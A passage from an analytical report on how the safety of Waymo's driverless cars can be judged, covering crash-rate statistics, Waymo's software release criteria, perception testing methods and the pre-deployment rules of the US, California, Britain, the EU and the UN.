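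By June 2026 Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of that distance, but the calculation holds only if nobody died. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash up to the end of 2024. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It reports three crashes with "serious injury or worse", and any number of them, from none to all three, could have been fatal.

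The choice of human rate matters here too. RAND's figure covers people killed on all roads, including freeways. In the IIHS data, which exclude freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate better matches the driving Waymo's cars do and the way Waymo counts crashes.

| Fatal events so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
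|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's 271 million miles would be enough, by the second benchmark, to show that its rate is no higher than the human one if it had been in at most one fatal crash. By RAND's benchmark, that distance would be slightly too short even if it had been in none. Koopman and Widen give a rate for Britain of one death per 192 million miles, so showing the same there would take 575 million miles without a death.

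Showing from deaths that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers takes billions of miles of driving. If the fleet's death rate is lower by a fraction d, the difference begins to stand out from chance once the fleet has driven the distance over which human drivers would have about 2.7 × (1 − d) / d² deaths. That distance is 5 billion miles for a fleet that is 20% safer and 22 billion for one that is 10% safer. Waymo drove between 3.5 and 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so at that pace 22 billion miles would take more than a century.

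Injury rates can stand in for death rates, since a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes probably has fewer deaths as well. Waymo also simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they cover only the kinds of crash that humans have, so they would miss any other ways a driverless car might kill people.

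### The case for not waiting

RAND's second study, by Kalra and Groves (2017), examines when to deploy autonomous vehicles. Waymo summarises it as a model that compares two policies under several assumptions: deploying cars whose crash rate is only slightly below the human rate, or waiting years for much safer cars. The study found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm. Koopman and Widen say the study popularised the idea that being 10% better than human drivers is enough.

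The argument for deploying early depends on whether the early cars improve, as a simplified version shows. Let D be the number of people human drivers would kill each year on the miles that driverless cars could take over. Deploying now with cars that are 10% safer saves 0.1D lives a year. Waiting ten years for cars that are 90% safer saves no lives during the wait and then 0.9D a year. If the early cars never improve, waiting will have saved more lives in total after 11 years and three months. If the early cars also become 90% safer by the tenth year, deploying now saves D more lives than waiting, and its total is never lower. Experience on the road might also bring the improvement forward, which would strengthen the case for deploying now.

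The argument therefore assumes that early deployment won't slow progress, but it could. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes, one involving an Uber test car in 2018 and the other a Cruise robotaxi, were enough to damage public confidence and end both programmes. If early crashes led to a ban that delayed the 90% safer cars by two years, the delay would result in 1.8D additional deaths, more than early deployment had prevented.

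A rule to deploy a new fleet once it is 10% safer than human drivers is also hard to apply, because nobody can show that the fleet kills 10% fewer people until it has driven billions of miles. The decision has to rely on injury data, simulation or the developer's judgement. If the estimate is wrong, today's road users bear a higher risk for the benefit of future ones, which Koopman and Widen regard as ethically controversial. This matters a great deal for a company that has just started, but much less for one with reductions in injury crashes as large as Waymo's.

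### Koopman's objections to a good average

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman agrees that a driverless car should cause no more harm overall than human drivers. He calls this a starting point and argues that a car can meet this standard and still be unacceptable.

He asks readers to imagine that all cars became autonomous and US road deaths fell from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim was a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. Few people would accept that result, despite the drop in deaths. This deliberately extreme example illustrates how one group's gains can offset another group's losses in an average, and the group that loses may be pedestrians who never ride in a robotaxi.

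Waymo's figures are good evidence that risk hasn't shifted onto pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, since injuries to each group fell by more than 80%. They don't show whether it has shifted onto smaller groups. If human drivers would have injured road workers in five of the 1,024 crashes, and Waymo's cars did so three times as often, the total reduction would still be at least 80%. Added harm to children near school buses or firefighters at crash scenes could be equally hard to find in the totals. Checking for shifted risk means choosing the groups in advance and counting injuries to each one separately, and for small groups it will take many years to get a clear answer.

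Koopman also objects to excusing careless driving because a fleet is safer overall, such as letting it run red lights because it saves lives by never driving drunk. One of his conditions is that the software should do nothing for which a human driver could lose their licence. A lack of injuries is a weak defence of a violation, because whether a car that passes a stopped school bus hurts anyone depends largely on where the children happen to be. The fact that people break traffic laws too didn't help Waymo in that case, because by the rough estimate in the section on the recall, its cars passed stopped buses more often per mile than human drivers did. Violations are also useful as evidence because they are far more common than deaths, so a regulator can detect a problem in weeks.

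The hardest objection to answer is that a whole fleet can share the same failure. Human drivers make mistakes mostly independently of each other, while thousands of robotaxis run the same software. Koopman and Widen mention that a faulty update, or a power cut that disables traffic lights, could cause many severe crashes at once. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and in normal operation kills 80% fewer people than human drivers would, about 0.4 a year instead of 2.2, but has a 5% chance each year of a fault that kills 50 people. The fault adds an average of 2.5 deaths a year, bringing the fleet's total to about 2.9, more than human drivers would cause. Yet there is an 86% chance that the fault won't occur in the first three years, and the fleet's record would then include about one death, compared with six or seven for human drivers.

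Unlike human drivers, a company can limit the harm from a fault by stopping its whole fleet within hours and by trying new software on a few cars first. If only 2% of the cars had the faulty release when the fault appeared, the expected toll would be one death instead of 50. Releasing software in stages works for faults that appear early, but a fault triggered only by a citywide power cut may stay hidden until every car has the software. Crash records can't rule out such a fault, so the company has to argue against it from how it designs and tests the system.

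Koopman proposes a set of minimum conditions for autonomous cars. They include causing no more total harm than comparable human-driven cars, not substantially increasing risk for any identifiable group, having no unresolved safety defects, and obeying road rules except where a reasonable driver would depart from them. A car needn't be perfect on any condition, but it must meet all of them, however well it does on any one.

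But every added condition is another reason to keep cars off the road when they would have prevented injuries. By Waymo's benchmark, its fleet prevents about 12 injury crashes a week, or about two with both of the sceptical adjustments above. As with the school buses, a restriction aimed at the specific failure would give up less of that benefit than a complete halt.

Koopman's list also includes the effect on the whole transport system, since cheap robotaxis may create extra traffic. Waymo replies that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit. Its case is even stronger for trips that replace human driving, because robotaxis with 18% of the human injury-crash rate would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before injury crashes increased. The reply fails for passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which is safer per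 passenger-mile than a car.

### What crash totals show about signs

The crash record sets some limit on how often Waymo's cars can miss stop signs. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, or one every 18 million miles. Suppose they pass one stop sign per mile and one missed sign in 100 leads to an injury crash. Even if missed stop signs caused all 15 crashes, the cars would have missed only about one sign in 180,000. But permanent stop signs are on Waymo's map, so this is a rate for the map and the cameras together.

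The crash totals show very little about how well a fleet reads signs that are not on the map. The fleet in the earlier illustration meets one unfamiliar sign every 10,000 miles and misses half of them. Over 271 million miles, it would miss about 13,600. If one miss in 1,000 injured somebody, these misses would account for about 14 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. Reading every unfamiliar sign correctly would improve the reported reduction in injury crashes from 82% to just under 84%, which is within the margin of error.

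Most missed signs cause no crash. The 24 known entries into closed freeway lanes and the 30 passes of stopped school buses added nothing to the injury count. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded the freeway entries anyway.

Waymo's crash record also applies only to the places where its cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the figures don't show how the cars will read a snow-covered sign in Denver.

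The software also changes, but Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about 20 in four weeks instead of ten, enough to notice. At the present mileage, a doubling of serious crashes would take nearly five years to show up as clearly, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then. Waymo says these statistics aren't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It decides that before each release, when the new software has no crash record of its own.

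## Waymo's criteria for releasing new software

Before each release, Waymo has to predict how safely the new software will drive. It bases this prediction on twelve criteria set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper written entirely by Waymo employees. None of the criteria is a minimum score for perception. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before making safety-relevant software updates, expanding into new areas or introducing a new vehicle.

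### Absence of unreasonable risk and the safety case

The review is meant to establish the absence of unreasonable risk, which is how industry standards define safety. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Under ISO 26262, an international standard on faults in car electronics, a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

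*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers make the definition testable by choosing acceptance criteria and validation targets. An acceptance criterion for stop signs might be that the car misses no more of them than an attentive driver would. If such a driver missed one in 10,000, the validation target could be 30,000 test encounters without a miss. By the rule of three, that would show with 95% confidence that the car meets the criterion.

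A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one. "The taxi service is acceptably safe in Phoenix" might depend on "the cars stop at stop signs", which might depend on test results and on the assumption that the map is up to date. A reviewer who knows the city put up a new stop sign yesterday can then challenge that assumption.

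Waymo's safety case covers the whole service, including remote assistance. Its main argument is that the company's review process is sound, so any release that passes it will be safe enough.

A safety case can mislead if the people who write it collect only favourable evidence. Favarò and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, attribute this concern to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. To address it, Waymo has the case written by a team that doesn't run the tests, and another reviewer checks it for bias. All of these people work for Waymo. The paper explains how the company builds its safety case but doesn't include the case itself.

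### The twelve criteria

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards, their causes and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes tests of its written requirements |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model of an attentive human |
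| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Situations with a high potential for injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
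| Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual driving, and whether staff close them on time |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in service |

Some of Waymo's release criteria concern its procedures more than its cars. For example, the work on bugs is complete when staff have dealt with every bug in scope. The list of bugs can be short because the software is good or because staff searched poorly.

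Perception affects most of the table, but five criteria matter most for signs.

**System safety.** Engineers list what could cause each hazard, including cases where every part works as designed but doesn't perform well enough, such as when a classifier gives an unfamiliar sign a familiar label. For each cause they haven't yet dealt with, they estimate how likely it is and how severe the worst plausible outcome would be. If the resulting risk is above a target, they have to reduce it. They can list "unfamiliar sign" as a cause without knowing which sign it will be, but to estimate its likelihood they need a count of how often the fleet encounters such signs.

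**Cybersecurity.** Waymo rates a weakness by how hard it would be to exploit and how much harm an attack could do. If it has the information, it may also consider how likely someone is to try. This approach suits altered signs, which may stop being rare once someone decides to attack. However, Favarò and colleagues don't mention altered signs, and they assign cybersecurity only to the "architectural" part of the system, meaning the vehicle, its sensors and its computing, so it is unclear whether a sticker on a stop sign would count as an attack.

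**Predicted collision risk.** Waymo combines collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of how those events could have gone. It then compares the predicted collision rates with a human benchmark and with earlier releases. A simulation built from past events can include only signs that some car has already encountered. It would also hide any new mistake in reading those signs if it gave the planning software a finished description of the scene instead of running the recognition software on the recorded sensor data. Favarò and colleagues don't specify which method Waymo uses.

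To check that the software follows traffic rules, Waymo staff first identify the rules that apply and turn them into testable requirements. The software must reach a minimum score on groups of test scenarios. For the most important rules, Waymo also compares predicted performance with a target, which can be a number of failures per mile or a success rate per encounter.

The choice between measuring failures per mile and success per encounter matters a great deal for rare signs. Suppose a car meets a certain sign once every 100,000 miles and gets it wrong half the time. That is five failures per million miles. If the same car passes a speed limit sign every mile and misreads one in 100,000, it has ten failures per million miles. Measured per mile, the car seems to handle the rare sign better, even though its success rate per encounter is 50% for that sign and 99.999% for speed limit signs.

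A success rate per encounter requires a reliable count of encounters. If the software doesn't register a sign, its records will omit both the encounter and the failure. Waymo would need people or separate software to search the recordings for signs the car missed.

In its high severity assessment, Waymo checks how many of the reasonably foreseeable high-injury situations its tests cover and how the software performs in them. It also looks for evidence that few such situations remain undiscovered. One possible measure is the rate at which it discovers new ones.

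A discovery rate can support a rough estimate of what is still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, puts the chance that the next case will be of a new kind at about the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of cases. If Waymo had recorded 5,000 dangerous situations and ten kinds had occurred only once, the next one would have about a 1 in 500 chance of being a new kind. Favarò and colleagues don't say how Waymo interprets its rate. The estimate holds only where the fleet already drives and only for situations that somebody noticed, so it doesn't cover a new city or a sign that the software misreads with high confidence.

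### Many signals and no published thresholds

Waymo sets a target for each criterion before the review starts. The paper doesn't give these targets, but it refers readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of them. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, and first have to settle which measures to use.

No single score determines whether Waymo releases new software, because each method covers only part of the risk and nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into one figure. Waymo instead considers all the results together and makes a qualitative judgement, which it calls signal-based evaluation. The experts responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, who make a recommendation to a Safety Board. No criterion has formal priority over the others, and one poor result seldom settles the decision,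 although single events have blocked releases in the past.

Using many criteria makes a fault more likely to be caught. If a fault had a 30% chance of showing up under each of twelve independent criteria, it would escape all of them only 1.4% of the time (0.7^12). But Waymo's criteria share data, so they aren't independent. If a road sign appears in none of the company's recordings, test scenarios or written requirements, most of the criteria will miss a fault in recognizing it, and the chance of that fault escaping them all will be far higher than 1.4%.

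The criteria may already have failed in this way. Waymo blames the school-bus violations on software released on 20 August 2025, three months after the paper came out. Waymo's description of its practice implies that this release went through the review, and if it did, the twelve criteria didn't stop it. Too few tests may have contained the kind of traffic that triggered the fault.

Because Waymo doesn't publish its targets, outsiders can't tell whether they were strict, whether a release met them, or whether the board approved a release that missed them. Setting targets in advance is a sensible safeguard against lowering them later, but only people inside the company can confirm that they weren't lowered. Waymo says its published crash data later confirm its predictions. The crash rates are low, but readers can't check them against the predictions because Waymo hasn't published those.

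The lack of agreed industry benchmarks is a weak reason for a company to keep its own figures private. Waymo could publish the predicted collision rate for each release, with its uncertainty, and later the observed rate. For rare signs, it could publish the number of encounters and failures. An industry-wide minimum is harder to set, because a threshold that suits a slow city service may be wrong for a freeway, and companies may design their software to pass the published test. Showing the full results to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement would reduce that problem.

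### An unfamiliar sign goes through the review

The red flood sign from the earlier example closes a road during floods, but the classifier labels it "stop" with 97.6% confidence. The car would stop, find no cross traffic and drive on towards the water.

The search for applicable traffic rules is the step most likely to catch the mistake before release, provided the state has announced the sign. Staff can then write a requirement that the car must not pass it, and the tests under verification and validation will show that the car does. System safety could help even without an announcement, if the engineers have considered unfamiliar signs and required some cautious response. That response works only if the software detects that the sign is unfamiliar, and here it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

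The high severity assessment could catch the danger even if nobody knew about the sign, because a flooded road is a foreseeable hazard. If the car reliably stops for deep water, misreading the sign does much less harm. The car swept away by a flood in San Antonio had detected the water but kept driving, so this protection wasn't reliable in April 2026.

Most of the other criteria would probably miss the mistake. Collision avoidance testing covers conflicts that other road users start, which can't happen on an empty road. Predicted collision risk would change only if a car had already had a crash or near miss at such a sign. The impeded progress criterion could even count against a better response, because a car that stopped and waited when it couldn't interpret the sign might be recorded as stranded.

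If a test car encounters the sign, a specialist may report the mistake as a bug, and the criteria for bugs and risk management then apply. Otherwise the fleet will encounter the sign in service, and field safety will have to handle the mistake. Waymo can respond by suspending all or part of the service.

When Waymo's Safety Board approves new software, it can limit the harm by requiring a staged release, capping the fleet's mileage and dividing those miles among cities. However, the early stages are unlikely to reveal this mistake. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and 2% of its cars get the new release, those cars cover 80,000 miles in the first week. If there is one flood sign per million miles, they have about an 8% chance of encountering at least one.

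### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

The flood sign causes trouble even though no part of the car breaks down. ISO 26262 doesn't deal well with such cases, because it assumes that engineers can specify everything a system should do. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) points out that nobody can fully specify perception. An engineer can define the voltage at which a circuit must shut down, but can't describe every image that shows a stop sign.

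ISO 21448 covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise because a system performs its intended function too poorly. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, and aims to minimise the set that is both unknown and hazardous. The flood sign belongs to that set until somebody at the company learns about it. Engineers can then test the car on it and correct the software so that the sign is no longer hazardous.

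*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It adds that the number of scenarios in a set doesn't measure risk. Learning 100 new parking signs removes more unknown scenarios than learning one road-closure sign, but it probably prevents less harm.

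ISO 21448 doesn't provide a number for acceptable risk either. The developer may choose a qualitative or quantitative criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how to divide that criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) explains that the reason for dividing it is that nobody can feasibly prove a very low rate of harm through driving alone.

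Suppose a company will accept one injury from misread signs per 100 million miles. To test this directly, its cars would have to drive 300 million miles without such an injury. If one misreading in 1,000 injures someone, the company can instead accept one misreading per 100,000 miles, and 300,000 miles without a misreading would be enough. This shorter test depends on the assumed injury rate. If one misreading in 100 injures someone, a car that just meets the target will cause ten times the accepted number of injuries.

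Testing can't find every unknown hazard, so the standard also requires the developer to keep monitoring the system in service, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Waymo's field safety criterion has the same purpose.

### Setting a requirement for perception itself

Hoss and colleagues asked what criteria a car must meet to perceive its surroundings "well enough", and found no common method for testing this. Their review focuses on other road users and mostly leaves out traffic signs. Of the standards they compared, UL 4600, a standard on safety cases for autonomous products, came closest to a requirement for perception. It called for developers to report at least how often the system misses objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there, but it set no maximum for either rate.

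A plain miss rate treats all signs alike, but developers can weight each sign by how much a miss matters:

weighted miss rate = (total weight of the missed signs) / (total weight of all signs)

Suppose a test has 900 parking signs with a weight of 1 and 100 stop signs with a weight of 100, for a total weight of 10,900. One release misses 20 parking signs, and another misses five stop signs. The unweighted miss rates are 2% and 0.5%, so the release that misses stop signs ranks higher. The weighted rates are 0.2% and 4.6%, which reverses the ranking. The weights are a judgement about harm, and a company could improve its score by changing them, so it should set and publish them before the test.

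Relevance also depends on distance. Vassilev and colleagues, at the US standards institute NIST, require recognition in time to stop. For a car at 30 mph on a dry road, the average confidence of their five detectors in a stop sign must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 metres away and must not fall below that afterwards. Low confidence at 80 metres is therefore acceptable, but first reaching 0.75 at 20 metres is too late.

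An average can hide a complete miss, because four detectors at 0.95 and one at zero still average 0.76. The rule also applies only to real stop signs, so software that detected stop signs everywhere would pass. Vassilev and colleagues say the threshold suits their scenario and isn't a universal benchmark.

### Perception contracts

Another approach is to work out how large an error the rest of the car can tolerate. A perception contract requires the perception system's estimate to stay within a set range around the true value. Engineers then prove that the controller keeps the vehicle safe for every estimate in that range. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with a bad speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the limit will never speed.

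Lane keeping is a small example. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) simulated an electric car that counted as unsafe if the middle of its front axle was more than 2 metres from the centre of the lane. To simplify their problem, suppose the controller always keeps the car's estimated position within 1.2 metres of the centre. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.7 metres, the true position is never more than 1.9 metres from the centre, and the car is safe. The proof doesn't require knowing how the neural network reads the camera image.

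If fog increases the possible error to 0.9 metres, the sum is 2.1 metres and the proof fails. The controller would then have to keep the estimate within 1.1 metres. An error range wide enough for all weather may leave so little room that the car can hardly drive. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) warns that such bounds can make the final guarantee drastically conservative, and proposes bounds that vary with the state of the vehicle.

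The proof holds only if the errors stay in range, and the evidence that they do comes from samples. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, studied a simulated aircraft that landed by camera. They searched for lighting conditions in which they could prove that it would stay on its approach path, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates were within the contract's range. The proof doesn't apply to the other 7.6%. All 30 simulated landings in the conditions they found were still safe, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Outside those conditions, eight of ten landings failed.

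The approved conditions depended on more than brightness. In nearly normal daylight, glare from the sun at certain angles hid the runway markings, but the same sun helped when the surroundings were dim. An operating domain defined as "daylight" would have included the conditions with glare.

A contract can also help while the vehicle is moving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) work backwards from the camera's estimate to the true situations that could have produced it, then let the controller respond to the riskiest. If the camera puts the car ahead at 40 metres and could be wrong by 10, the controller acts as if the distance were 30. This prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios, and the corrected trips took 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues think that in the other 12, the true situation may have been outside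 the range their software had learned.

All of these methods struggle with new scenes because someone has to name the relevant conditions in advance. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to do so, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) assumes that an expert can list a finite set of conditions and provide data for each. A range measured only in rain and fog can't be relied on in smoke. Hsieh and colleagues caution that, even for listed conditions, the share of estimates within the range isn't the probability that the car is safe, because the test conditions may not occur in the same proportions on the road.

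Signs add a further difficulty, because a misread sign gives the car the wrong meaning rather than a slightly wrong distance. A contract for signs would have to give a set of possible meanings, and the car would have to be safe under each. For the flood sign, the set would need to include "road closed" even though the classifier is 97.6% sure of "stop". If the set included "road closed" only for signs that look unfamiliar, the proof would depend on a detector of unfamiliar signs, with the misses and false alarms described earlier. If it included "road closed" every time the classifier said "stop", engineers could prove that the car would never pass the flood sign, but the car would also be unable to pass ordinary stop signs.

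## What the law requires before deployment

Waymo decides for itself when new software is ready. US federal law doesn't require anyone's approval first, but California requires a permit. In the European Union, a public authority has to approve the vehicle in advance, and Britain is setting up a similar system. None of these jurisdictions appears to set a minimum share of signs that a car must recognise. They have broader requirements about safety and traffic law, and whoever applies these has a lot of discretion in judging whether a car reads signs well enough.

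### The United States: certification first, recall afterwards

NHTSA sets federal vehicle safety standards, but manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that they mainly suit vehicles with human drivers. No federal standard tests whether a car's software can read a stop sign, an ability that states check in human drivers before licensing them.

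Under federal law, a driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet every standard and be deployed without advance permission. A car without them may break rules written for cars with a driver, and its maker then needs an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 cars a year. The need for advance permission therefore depends on the car's controls, regardless of how well it perceives the road.

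Most of the recent federal proposals would make it easier to build cars without manual controls. NHTSA has proposed three changes to the standards for such cars, and Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a plan to stop requiring a brake pedal. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) covers exemptions for commercial fleets. In July 2026, however, the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

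Two bills on autonomous vehicles have advanced in House committees, but those votes did not change the law. The SELF DRIVE Act would require federal standards for autonomous vehicles by September 2027 and override state restrictions. It advanced in the House Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. A House committee approved the second bill, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Part of this bill would require manufacturers of autonomous commercial vehicles, such as trucks, to show in a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as those with human drivers. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* adds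 that the safety case would have to cover specific abilities, including recognising school buses and stopping safely when the vehicle leaves its operating domain. Manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles.

For now, the main federal control is the recall. NHTSA can act once it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, or the company can file a recall itself, as Waymo did over school buses. NHTSA relies partly on crash reports that companies must send it. In 2026 it asked for permission to continue a shortened version of that reporting for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. If a vehicle ignores a sign but doesn't cause a crash, NHTSA has to learn of it from the company, the police or the news.

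### California's permits

In California, the DMV decides whether a company may deploy driverless cars, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. A company must first test with a safety driver and then without one. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase for light vehicles.

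Completing the required 50,000 miles in each phase is weak evidence of safety. By the benchmark Waymo uses, average human drivers on its streets have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so they would have an 83% chance of driving that far without one. If a certain sign appears once per million miles, a test car has about a 5% chance of meeting it in each phase. The required mileage can expose common faults, but evidence about rare signs must come from other sources.

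Under California's original deployment rules of 2018, much of the evidence for a car's safety was the manufacturer's own certification. The manufacturer had to certify that its cars would follow traffic law within their operating domain, could not drive themselves outside it, and met industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks. It also had to certify that it had tested the cars and was satisfied that they were safe. The DMV could reject an application, but it didn't run its own test of whether the cars could read signs.

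California's 2026 rules make it easier for the DMV to find out how vehicles behave after deployment. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can learn from these notices when a vehicle ignored a sign but caused no crash. It can also restrict a permit, as it did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

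Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules also require remote assistants to meet training standards and hold a driving licence. An agent doing this work wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. Training and a licence should reduce such mistakes, but a qualified assistant can still misread a poor picture.

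### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary will decide whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" in stated places and circumstances. Under the Act, a vehicle drives "safely" if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for either.

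The government has to set out part of the meaning in a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the statement's two aims are to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for judging human driving. British courts treat driving below this standard as careless and driving far below it as dangerous. A car could therefore have a better crash record than the average driver and still fall short of the standard.

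The UK government published a draft statement of safety principles on 17 June 2026 and will use the final version to decide whether a vehicle can be authorised, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft has ten principles. They are based on behaviours the government associates with careful and competent drivers. The Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups these behaviours into five themes: vehicle control, anticipating and perceiving hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions.

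The statement was still a draft when the consultation closed on 9 September. According to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2026), the government expects the full system to be in place by late 2027. The government will also use the principles to assess authorised fleets every year, so a fault that nobody found before authorisation could count against a company later, even without a crash.

### European type approval

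In the European Union, a manufacturer applies to a national approval authority, which examines the design of a vehicle type and can then approve it for sale across the Union. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must provide documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to passengers or other road users in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. The authority also assesses how the manufacturer manages safety, and the system is tested on a track and on public roads.

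DGITM (2022), a department of the French transport ministry, summarises the technical requirements. The system must do the driving within its operating domain and obey the highway code and speed limits of the country it is in. A separate part of the regulation requires the car to recognise when the conditions of its operating domain no longer hold and, if necessary, bring itself to a safe stop. A car that enters a flooded road because it misread a sign may fail both requirements.

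Even after type approval, each country regulates how driverless services operate on its roads, and France has its own decree for automated passenger transport. The EU also caps registrations at 1,500 per vehicle type per year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 removed the cap for cars that only park themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The cap still limits robotaxis, though 1,500 of them driving 40,000 miles a year each would cover 60 million miles.

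The regulation as adopted in 2022 also contains something close to a numerical threshold. A footnote suggests, as an indication, a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify it. To compare this with human drivers, divide it by the average speed:

deaths per mile = deaths per hour / miles per hour

At 30 mph, the European limit is one death per 300 million miles. That is 36% lower than the British rate of one per 192 million miles, mentioned in the section on crash comparisons, and 69% lower than RAND's US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. These national rates cover all roads and all drivers, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what a robotaxi should achieve on city streets.

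The result also depends heavily on speed. At 15 mph, which is plausible for a taxi in heavy traffic, the same limit allows one death per 150 million miles, 28% above the British rate. A slower car covers fewer miles in an hour, so it can meet the hourly limit with a higher death rate per mile. This is odd for a safety target, because passengers want to travel a distance rather than spend time in the car.

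Nobody could show that a new vehicle meets the limit through test driving alone. By the rule of three, this would take 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. Waymo's whole record to June 2026 is less than a third of that. The approval authority therefore has to rely on simulation, tests of particular situations and the manufacturer's safety case.

### The United Nations regulation

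On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved two texts on automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of them, Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the regulation on 30 July. It will count as adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so in December 2026 it is still legally a draft.

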